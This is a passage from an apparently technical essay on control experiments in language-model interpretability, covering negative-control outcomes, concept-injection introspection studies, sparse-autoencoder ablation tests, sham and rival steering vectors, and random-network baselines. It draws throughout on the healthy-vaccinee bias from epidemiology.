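| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The vaccine seemed most protective before it could have had any effect. The study concludes that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole association during the season. Adjusting for diagnoses in the medical records didn't help and moved every estimate further from 1.

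Dividing the ratio during the season by the ratio before it doesn't remove the bias, because the calculation assumes that the bias was equally strong in both periods. For deaths, it gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. The ratios in the table move towards 1 over time, as they would if people who were already dying tended to miss the vaccination and died within months. If the bias faded steadily and the vaccine had no effect, the ratio during the season would be near the geometric mean of the other two, which is 0.54 for deaths and 0.83 for pneumonia. The observed values were 0.56 and 0.82. This rough calculation makes a large benefit unlikely, though it can't exclude a modest one.

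*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes a dispute over whether deaths outside the influenza season are a valid control. One objection was that some influenza circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine might prevent deaths then too. That would violate the first condition, but it doesn't explain why the apparent protection was stronger before the season than during it. Another objection was that many frail patients do get vaccinated. But when a later analysis of one of the disputed databases used a method that imitates random assignment, the effect outside the season disappeared, which supports the explanation that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

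Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which bias they are looking for, which way it should shift the estimate and what they will count as a null result. Control outcomes rarely share every confounder with the outcome being studied, so researchers should also state which confounders matter most. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

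### Control outcomes in a language model

In a study of a language model, the control outcome can be another token, another position or the answer to another question:

| Claim | Control outcome | Bias it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A latent promotes "Wait" because it represents doubt | The score of "So" at the same position | The latent promotes any word that opens a sentence |
| Ablating the latent removes doubt | Predictions at sentence ends in a passage the model is copying | The ablation disrupts all sentence ends |
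| A model answers "yes" because it detected a change to its activations | Its answer to "Is the Earth flat?" after the same change | The change raises "yes" for any question |

In the first row, the probability of "So" can't serve as the score, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Ablations A and C in the earlier example both lower "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.18. Ablation C acts only on "Wait", but the probability of "So" still rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The logarithm of the ratio between "So" and everything other than "Wait" avoids this problem because it doesn't change under ablation C. It falls by 0.98 under ablation A, which shows that A also acts on "So".

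In comparisons without an intervention, the probability of a token earlier in the text can serve as a negative-control outcome, because a latent's activity at token 400 can't affect the probability of "Wait" at token 300. Suppose both positions end a sentence, and the probability of "Wait" at token 400 averages 12% in texts where the latent is active there and 5% in the others. If the same two groups already averaged 10% and 5% at token 300, most of the difference existed before the activity at token 400, perhaps because the problems in the first group were harder. The comparison should leave out texts where the latent was already active by token 300, since that activity could have raised the probability of "Wait" there.

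Control outcomes are also easier to measure in language models. Bots and colleagues note that a case–control study needs a second group of participants for a negative-control outcome. Researchers studying why a model emitted "Wait" can measure "So" as the control outcome at the same positions.

### A model that says "yes" to an injected thought

Control questions are best developed in research on introspection. In an experiment that Anthropic first ran on its Claude models, researchers compute a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, and add it to a model's activations. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" this way and ask whether it detects one. If the model answers "yes", it may have detected the injection, or the injection may have made "yes" more likely in answer to any question.

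*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without an injection, Qwen never claimed to detect one in 30 trials, nor did Llama in 50. With an injection, the share of coherent answers that claimed a detection varied by layer and reached 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama.

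Lederman and Mahowald first used 20 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", to check whether injection made Qwen more likely to say "yes" in general. For most of the questions, injection produced "yes" in less than 3% of trials. The main exception among the questions that Qwen normally answered with "no" was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. This may be related to how often Qwen said "apple", which was its answer in 75% of the trials where it claimed a detection but named the wrong concept.

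The blunt questions are a weak test for two reasons. Each figure is an average over 15 layers and five strengths, so a layer where injection produced "yes" 30% of the time would raise the average by only 2 percentage points if the other 14 showed no such bias. The questions also lack the detection question's unusual framing, which includes a researcher, injections and 50% control trials.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote closer controls that kept this framing. In some, they asked the model whether the researcher had given it a new experience, such as having hands. In another, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At one of the combinations of layer and strength where detection seemed most convincing, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent answers and said "yes" to the cow question in 16.3%. Detection rates at these settings were higher, roughly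 30% to 60%. The controls suggest that a tendency to say "yes" could account for a sizeable part of the detection rate, though probably not all.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed the model a conversation between a researcher and another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, the model answered "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself. They take this as a reason to doubt the detection claims at those layers.

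Closer controls can violate the first condition. A model that did detect something unusual in its activations might be more likely to affirm any strange claim in the same setting, including one about hands or about another model, so real detection would affect the control. The blunt questions are less likely to have this problem, but they are also less likely to share the bias. No single question can fully satisfy both conditions, so it makes sense to use several that vary in how closely they resemble the real one.

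The question about another model also led to a mistake. At some early layers, Qwen said "yes" much less often about the other model than about itself, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald put the question about Qwen itself into a similarly long prompt, "yes" became about as rare as it was for the other model. When they used a short prompt to ask about another model called "Chat", "yes" became far more common, though often still less common than in the original experiment. They no longer treat the gap as strong evidence. The long prompts also presented the experiment as a quoted conversation, so either the length or the quoting could have made "yes" rarer.

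### What different control questions can rule out

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model about it, so the injected vector couldn't act directly on the answer. When the model had no further information, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document on how introspection could work in a language model, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

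They used four kinds of control question:

| Kind of question | Example | Usual probability of "yes" | Change after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | about 0% | less than 0.2 points |
| Always yes | Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | about 100% | less than 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | about 50% | at most 8.0 points |
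| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | unreliable | up to 25.8 points |

The ambiguous questions are much better evidence against a general push towards "yes" than the always-no questions, because a large increase in the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), barely changes a probability near zero. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of 4.4 in the log-odds. If injection added 4.4 to the log-odds of "yes" for every question, a question that started at 0.001% would rise only to 0.08%, while an ambiguous question would rise from 50% to 99%. The ambiguous questions moved by 8 points at most.

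Injection might instead make the model less certain of every answer, moving all log-odds towards zero. This would show up on the always-no questions but not on ambiguous ones, whose log-odds are already near zero. For the introspection question, the log-odds of "yes" went from −4.8 to −0.4. If a question started with a 0.001% probability of "yes", shrinking its log-odds by the same proportion would raise that probability to 27%, but no increase close to that size occurred.

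So neither simple bias accounts for the result, as long as rises and falls on individual questions didn't cancel out in the averages. The confusing questions are harder to dismiss, because in several conditions their answers shifted more than answers to the introspection question did. Injection may especially affect answers the model is unsure about. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that their control questions can't definitively establish introspection.

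*Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, measures the change in the logit difference between "yes" and "no". For each model, it subtracts the change on factual questions from the change on the detection question. The result averaged 0.013 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.16) but ranged from −2.83 to +4.14 across models, so the average describes hardly any of them.

The study found that injection mostly moved answers towards uncertainty, and moved the most certain answers furthest. This makes the subtraction unreliable. Suppose injection halves every logit difference, so the detection question moves from −4 to −2 and the factual question moves from −10 to −5. If the model also detects the injection, and this adds 2 to the detection question, the total changes are 4 and 5. The score is then 4 − 5 = −1, even though the model detected the injection. A factual question that also started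 at −4 would give the correct score of 2, so researchers should match control questions to detection questions on their starting logit difference.

As another check, the study reversed the questions. It asked "Was this a control trial?", which a model that detects an injection should answer "no", along with factual questions such as "Is the Earth round?". In the largest Qwen model, injection moved both kinds of answer towards "no". Without the factual questions, the shift on the control-trial question would have looked like introspection. Results from other models fit neither a push towards "yes" nor a loss of certainty.

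One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers replied that the study had left the injection on while the models answered. This adds noise to the choice between "yes" and "no", and it can make a model name the concept without having detected anything. The reply is convincing about naming the concept, but it doesn't explain all the disagreement, since Lederman and Mahowald found almost the same detection rate at several layers when they stopped the injection before the answer.

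### A year of replications

Other experiments gave mixed results, partly because they counted different things as success. The LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* looked for coherent answers in which the model immediately claimed a detection and named the right concept, and found none. Lederman and Mahowald, who studied the same model, counted any coherent claim of detection. The model named the right concept in only 0.7% to 12.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer. The failed replication is therefore better evidence against detection and naming together than against detection alone.

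The same prompt can also affect models differently. The document that helped Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained small models to detect injections and used "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as a control question. It reports that log p(yes) − log p(no) averaged −0.006 on this question and correlated at 0.999 with the same measure on the detection question. The paper concludes that there was no general tendency to say "yes", but both figures cast doubt on this. An average near zero means that "yes" and "no" were about equally likely, although the model should have strongly preferred "no". The correlation means that the settings that made "yes" more likely relative to "no" for detection also did so for arithmetic, which is what a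 general bias would produce.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) had a better result with six models that process both images and text. On unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", the models answered "yes" at most 8% of the time after a concept injection, compared with 5% to 10% without one or with random directions. As with the blunt questions, this is good evidence against a large general bias toward "yes" but weaker evidence against one specific to the detection prompt.

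A bias towards "yes" can't help a model answer a question that isn't yes-or-no. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked three models which of ten positions had received the injection, and chose the tokens so that the models didn't favour particular positions beforehand. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the study shuffled the position labels.

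Even if control questions ruled out every bias towards "yes", they wouldn't show what a model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own state or only react to something irregular. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, it found that models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a comparable change to the input text.

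### Enriched features that fail an ablation test

For a sparse autoencoder, the control outcome can be the model's predictions of other tokens. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained autoencoders on two layers in each of two small Pythia models. It linked each latent to the next token that was most over-represented where the latent was active. A latent passed the enrichment test if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall.

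The study first tried the test on four kinds of null feature in each of the four layers: random directions, scrambled features, features that almost never fired, and noisy copies of real latents. All 16 failed, as they should. But these were easy cases, because even the noisy copies, which should have been the hardest to reject, kept relatively little of the originals' enrichment.

Next, the study took the 150 most enriched latents from each layer, removed each one from the model's activations and measured how much the loss rose on separate text. Its score for a latent f linked to concept C is

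S(f) = (rise in loss on C − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error of that difference.

Here "on C" means positions where the next token is the concept's token. The loss at other positions is the negative-control outcome, because removing a concept-specific latent should raise it only slightly, while general damage should raise the loss at both kinds of position. A latent passed if its score was above 1.96 and the loss on C rose.

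Suppose removing a latent raises the loss by 0.30 on C and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. The score is 2.8, and the latent passes. If the loss elsewhere rises by 0.28 instead, the score is only 0.2. If the increases are 0.30 and 0.02 but the concept is rare and the standard error is 0.20, the score is 1.4. The latent then fails because there is too little data, even though its effect is the same size as in the first case.

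Each enriched latent also had three matched controls, which were latents from the same layer with similar activity but a different top concept. Of the 600 enriched latents, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the test text and 4 had no suitable control. The remaining 405 gave these results:

| Model and layer | Latents tested | Enriched latents that passed | Matched controls that passed | Did the positive controls work? |
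|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | yes |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | yes |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | no |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | no |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the enriched latents lacked support from ablation, even though the enrichment test had rejected every null feature. The comparison with matched controls slightly exaggerates the difference, because a control latent's own concept counts as "elsewhere", so removing the latent tends to lower its score. But the gap would still be large even if 2.5% of controls had passed, the rate expected by chance.

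The positive controls were directions calculated from the gradient of the concept token's logit, which should strongly affect that token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them. If it were equally sensitive to real latents, the 40% pass rate would mean that about 44% of latents have a real effect. Real latents probably have weaker effects than these directions, so the true share could be higher. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect on the concept's token, so the failures there are hard to interpret.

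The result also depends on the intervention. When the study activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% had a concept-specific effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Failing the ablation test therefore doesn't show that a latent has no effect on its concept.

Passing doesn't fully establish a specific effect either, because the latent is inactive at many of the positions elsewhere. Suppose removing a latent raises the loss by 0.5 wherever the latent is active, whatever token comes next. If it is active at 40% of the positions before C and at 5% of the others, the average rise is 0.20 on C and 0.025 elsewhere, so the damage looks specific to C. For a "Wait" latent, a better control outcome would be the loss at positions where the latent is active but another token follows. In the example above, the loss at active positions would rise by 0.5 whether or not C follows.

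### From the control result to the claim

Suppose injection has no visible effect on a control question. To conclude that the detection result is free of the suspected bias, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The bias would also affect the control question.
2. It would have a comparable effect there.
3. No other effect on the control question cancels it.
4. The experiment had enough data and a sensitive enough measure to detect it.

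Any of these can fail. The second fails for the probability of "yes" on an always-no question, where even a strong push may not produce a visible change. The third may fail in Lederman and Mahowald's data, because injection often favoured "no" over "yes" in the middle layers on their blunt questions. If injection also raised "yes" in another way, the two effects could partly cancel.

The fourth premise depends on the number of trials. Lederman and Mahowald found no false detections in 30 trials of Qwen without an injection, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. At the layer with the weakest effect, only 3.6% of Qwen's coherent answers after an injection included a claim of detection, so 30 trials without one are too few to show that injection made any difference there.

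Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that no finite sample can prove that an association is exactly zero, and that a small bias in the control outcome can accompany a large one in the real outcome. Bots and colleagues add that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that weaken an association, such as measurement error. A positive control can be more useful for those.

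If injection raises the rate of "yes" answers to the control question, the researcher can attribute the increase to the suspected bias only if nothing else could have caused it. Qwen's answers about fruit may reflect its preference for apples, in which case they tell us little about the detection question. Excluding incoherent answers, as Lederman and Mahowald did, could also raise the rate of "yes." Suppose injection leads to 10 clear "yes" answers and 90 "no" answers to the cow question, but 60 of the "no" answers are garbled. "Yes" then makes up 25% of the coherent answers but only 10% of all answers. If the detection question produces fewer garbled answers, this problem affects mainly the control.

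Several controls may also disagree. Bots and colleagues warn that averaging them can hide bias that individual controls show, and so suggest ranking controls in advance by how well they meet the conditions. For a detection question, a factual question with the same framing and the same starting logit difference should rank above one about penguins.

Researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect on the control must be to count as null. If ablating a latent lowers the logit of "Wait" by 0.50 relative to a reference token, they might count the control as null only if its whole 95% interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. An estimate of 0.02 would qualify with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, but not with one from −0.40 to 0.44, which is compatible with a bias almost as large as the effect.

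## Sham and competing interventions

Researchers can also keep measuring the probability of "Wait" but replace the intervention with a sham that lacks the claimed content. If the sham changes the probability just as much, the claimed content probably doesn't explain the effect.

### What each control leaves unexplained

Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations just before "Wait", subtracts the average over random positions, and calls the result a doubt vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes (steering) makes "Wait" more likely. The table lists controls for steering and patching, roughly from weakest to strongest.

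| Control | What it rules out if its effect is smaller | What could still explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | "Wait" was just as likely anyway | Any disturbance might have the same effect |
| A random direction | Any edit at that place has the same effect | The claimed vector may be longer |
| A random direction of equal size | Only the size of the edit matters | Anything the claimed vector shares with other meaningful vectors |
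| A donor with the same answer but another computation | The patch only carries the answer | The wording or numbers that differ between the two donors |
| A donor with the same computation as the recipient | Context from any similar prompt has the same effect | The donors' answers may differ too |
| A vector built the same way for a rival target | Only what the two vectors share matters | One vector may be stronger, or the targets may differ in another way |

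In a constructed example, the doubt vector raises the logit of "Wait" relative to "of" by 1.5. A random direction of equal size raises it by 0.1, and a vector built for "So" in the same way as the doubt vector raises it by 1.2. The doubt vector seems to add 1.4 when compared with the random direction, but it adds only 0.3 when compared with the "So" vector. Most of the effect comes from something both vectors contain, perhaps a push towards starting a new sentence.

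Random directions are weak controls because activation vectors have thousands of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any direction fixed in advance. If emitting the token "Wait" depends on one direction, adding a random vector moves the activation only about 1/64 as far along it as adding a vector of equal length that points in that direction. A larger effect than a random vector's therefore shows that the direction matters, but not what it represents.

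### Random heads from the same layers

The matching control for ablating attention heads is to ablate an equal number of random heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) used this control for four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, such as the correct name in the name task, and used mean ablation. For each comparison, Xu drew ten random sets from the same layers as the selected heads, excluding the selected heads themselves. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last column, calculated from these changes, is the gap between selected and random heads divided by the standard deviation of the random sets.

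| Model and task | Selected heads | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, name task | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Pythia, name task | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMo, next item in a sequence | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Pythia, next item in a sequence | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Xu emphasises the ratio of 34, but its denominator is close to zero. With ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1, the true average for random heads could easily be −3, which would make the ratio 6. The Pythia heads in the second row stand out slightly more when measured in standard deviations. The smallest possible p-value with ten draws is 1/11, or 0.09.

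Matching control heads only by layer works poorly for OLMo's sequence task. All five selected heads are in the first layer, where the model processes its input, and removing almost any five heads there does great damage. It might work better to choose control heads whose removal damages an unrelated task about as much as removing the selected heads does.

Ablating heads as a group can also hide opposite effects among the individual heads. On a task about which person lives in which city, Xu ablated OLMo's five selected heads one at a time. Accuracy fell by 6, 10 and 17 points for three of them, rose by 13 for another and hardly changed for the last. In Pythia, removing all five selected heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, while removing random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. The selected heads attended to the right word but interfered with the task.

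### Donors with the same computation or the same answer

Patching allows closer controls because the researcher can choose what the donor shares with the recipient. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used donors chosen this way to test whether attention heads carry the operation that a prompt asks for. The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

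In the main example, a Qwen model answers questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (units of natural logarithm), which divides its probability by 6.5. On other kinds of question, the drop was at most 0.486 nats. A simple classifier could also read task information from the heads' activations. For the leading head, restoring the original activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the ablation damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. These results are consistent with the head signalling whether to add or subtract, but they don't establish it.

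If a first-layer head carries the operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt (the donor) into a subtraction prompt (the recipient) should make the model add. The patch raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. But a donor that required the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338, and other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from the donor's prompt, not the operation. That is plausible for a first-layer head, which reads the tokens before any other layer has combined them.

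None of the other heads tested this way clearly transferred a computation either. In a Mistral model, restoring one head at the prompt positions fully repaired the damage to performance on date questions, but moving its state to a prompt with the opposite request changed the donor's answer by only 0.001. Patching each recipient with its own activations had almost no effect, so the patching code wasn't disturbing the model.

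Same-answer donors were an important control for part of another Qwen head, which responds to requests for the largest or smallest item. Injecting its signal raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, and larger doses had larger effects. These results are consistent with a weak transfer, but donors with the same answer and a different computation could have a similar effect. On ten prompts where the top answers were nearly tied, the injection never changed the model's choice.

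Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if the model's top choice changes and the effect is larger than the controls'. The top choice doesn't have to change to support a claim about one emitted token. If a patch raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.05 to 0.30 and patches from matched donors don't, the patch helps explain the token even if "So" remains more likely.

### How much a failed transfer proves

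Quirke ran the full set of donor controls in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and most of these results lack confidence intervals. The figures of 1.209 and 1.338 show no sign of an effect specific to addition, but given these limits they don't show that the control had a larger effect.

Quirke also tried two positive controls to check that the method could detect a transferable state. One used a function vector, a direction computed from worked examples of a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. The method can supply a missing instruction, but this control doesn't show that it can override an existing one, as the transfer between addition and subtraction required.

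The other positive control did override an instruction. Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add or subtract numbers modulo 10. In one of the three resulting models, a compact internal state carried the instruction, and the intervention raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control of equal size. The other two models didn't form a strong state of this kind, so they couldn't be used to test the method. The successful intervention also acted on the activation vector that passes between layers, whereas the main experiment patched the output of individual heads.

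A later experiment gives a clearer bound. In expressions such as (a ± b) × c, the direction that separates plus from minus was easy to read from Qwen's activations. Adding it produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.9%. Adding it one way barely affected the output, so the result for those 32 trials is weaker evidence. Quirke also had no positive control at that layer, and the operation might be spread over several positions or components.

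### Donors from another item

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studied how models handle a word with a temporary new meaning. The design follows the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A prompt might state that "small" means "big" in this game and then ask for a synonym of "small". The model should prefer "big" to the familiar answer "tiny". A neutral version gives the same new meaning to a word with weaker associations, such as "item".

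The familiar word reduces the lead of "big" over "tiny". To restore it, Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later word in the question. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this restored 92% to 106% of the lost lead on average. Wang then took the activation for the new meaning from another item and kept the other two patches unchanged. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. For Gemma-2-2B, the average changes in logits were:

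| Source of the activation for the new meaning | Correct word | Familiar word | Lead of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

The donor from another item lowered the familiar word's logit more than the correct donor did, so the wrong donor would have seemed better if that logit had been the only measure.

The swap's effect could mean that the activation at "big" stores the link between "small" and "big", or only that it stores the word "big". A donor from another item usually has a different new meaning, such as "cold", so the patch overwrites the word as well as any link. Wang notes that separating the two explanations requires a donor with the same target word. For example, the donor could state that "slow" means "big". If it restored the lead just as well, the activation would probably carry the word but not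 its link to "small".

### A vector built for the rival target

A steering vector can contain more than the concept it is named after. For example, an instruction to reason like a Kantian differs from a neutral one both in requesting an ethical framework and in specifying which one. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) separated these two differences by comparing a vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with one for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

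Xu and Sun gave moral dilemmas to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, then with an instruction that defined one moral framework. To make each of their main vectors, they averaged the difference between the activations under the two prompts, at the last prompt token in layer 20 of 32, and scaled the result to length 1. They then added a multiple of the vector to the activations at that token and at every token the model generated. A separate language model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework.

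The specificity of the Kantian vector is

S(K) = Y_K(Kantian vector) − Y_K(utilitarian vector),

where Y_K is the Kantian score of the response. The specificity of the utilitarian vector, S(U), uses the utilitarian score and swaps the vectors, and the test reports the average of the two. Suppose the Kantian score is 0.40 without steering, 0.60 with the Kantian vector and 0.58 with the utilitarian one. The Kantian vector seems to add 0.20, but its specificity is only 0.02. A random vector can't reveal this, because it doesn't contain the request to apply a framework. Xu and Sun therefore describe the rival vector as a negative-control exposure, epidemiology's term for a second exposure that shares the confounding but lacks the claimed effect.

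Averaging S(K) and S(U) mostly corrects for one vector being stronger than the other. Suppose neither vector is specific, but the Kantian one raises both scores by 0.20 and the utilitarian one raises both by 0.10. Then S(K) is +0.10, S(U) is −0.10, and the average is zero. If the utilitarian score responds half as strongly to both vectors, S(U) is −0.05 and the average is 0.025, even though neither vector is specific.

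Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, which is half a point on their six-point scale. They ruled out a useful difference only if the one-sided 95% upper bound was below 1/12 and a second statistical test gave the same result. A small estimate with a wide interval was treated as undetermined. They used prompting as the positive control, and also built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones to check that steering could pass the test.

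| Average specificity | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework instructions in the prompt | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Framework vectors, main dose | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone instructions in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At the main dose, the upper bounds over 32 dilemmas were at most 0.035, well below the margin. The tone vectors passed in all three models at twice their natural length (the length of the average difference before scaling), so the test can detect steering vectors that do different things.

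The angle between two vectors helps explain the contrast. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the part that separates them makes up (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length. The framework vectors had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90, which gives a share of 5% to 8%. The tone vectors had a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5, which gives 25% to 40%. The part shared by the framework vectors was also similar to the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework, and less similar to the effect of adding filler text.

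### Limits of the rival-vector test

Two vectors that have no effect will also look interchangeable. The main dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural length. In Qwen, 31% of the matched pairs of responses were identical word for word, and most of those also matched the response without steering. The larger doses are a better test, but their results are less uniform. At twice the natural length, the difference between the OLMo vectors exceeded the margin, and the results for the other two pairs were undetermined. Both OLMo vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further, so they differed mainly in strength. At that dose, the quality of some responses also fell below the study's limits.

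The Kantian scores are somewhat uncertain, because a second evaluator's scores correlated with the first's at only 0.22 to 0.34. Still, both sets of scores supported the same conclusions at the doses both evaluators scored in the main experiment. This noise could hide a small difference between the vectors, but not one as large as prompting produced.

The study also shows why random vectors are still necessary. Xu and Sun isolated the direction that separates the two frameworks and added it at its natural length. This moved the scores apart by about a tenth as much as prompting did. A random vector as long as the framework vectors had about the same effect, because it lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian one unchanged. Without that control, the first result could have passed for a weak success. Larger doses of the separating direction had 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting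 before quality fell too far, compared with at most about 13% for a random vector of similar size.

A "Wait" vector and a "So" vector can go through the same test. As with control outcomes, the score should be a logit relative to a third token, because raising the probability of "So" automatically lowers that of "Wait".

### Randomly initialised networks

The controls so far test one intervention in a trained model. A network with random weights can test the whole method, including how a latent is found and named. If the same search finds an equally convincing "Wait" latent in the random network, the one in the trained model isn't evidence of a mechanism learned in training.

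*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the full method to the trained network and to B random ones, then computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The paper applied the test to simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, using 100 random networks each time. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, the classifiers could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than they did on the random networks. When the task was identifying parts of speech, they did significantly better than on the random networks only at the middle layers.

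Random networks do well because their layers preserve some of the information in the input. For example, a classifier could partly predict where places are from the input embeddings of their names, with an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through random layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained model's last layers gave a significantly higher R², so training had added some information about location.

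This comparison kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training mattered at all, instead of what the later layers added. Other options are resetting a single layer or using a checkpoint from early in training. For a "Wait" latent, the random network should be run on texts that the trained model wrote, so that both process the same full stops and the same words before "Wait".

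Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with one part fixed at random values. In one version the latents' directions were random, and in another the patterns that activate them were. A milder version let the directions move, but only while their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

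| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. A test on artificial data with 3,200 known features supports this conclusion. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance.

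However, the milder baseline isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so these latents could learn a lot. Everything except the frozen part was also trained in the other baselines. The results are good evidence that the scores don't distinguish well between autoencoders, but weaker evidence that trained latents are no better than random ones.

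### What a plausible explanation of a random network proves

A match between trained and random networks undermines a claim about what training produced, but doesn't show that the information found is absent or that the trained model doesn't use it. Sometimes the method does produce spurious findings, as with uncorrected searches over thousands of latents. But the classifiers for parts of speech found real information, since much of it is already in the input. It would be wrong to claim that the trained layers had computed it.

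The remedy is also disputed. One view is that each failure is a flaw in a particular method, which a better method will fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. Another view is that explanations should be judged by how useful they are. The paper shares this practical aim but points out that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also give false positives.

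The paper argues that beating random networks is a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In its example, two redundant components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Ablating only B suggests that A explains the behaviour, while ablating only A suggests that B does. However, when the input is 0, setting only A to 1 changes the output to 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. Setting only B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters.

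A random network is most useful for checking how a researcher found and named a "Wait" latent. It can't replace the sham and competing interventions at the emission position, because it has no learned tendency to write "Wait" that an ablation could remove.

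## Residual confounding after matching and adjustment

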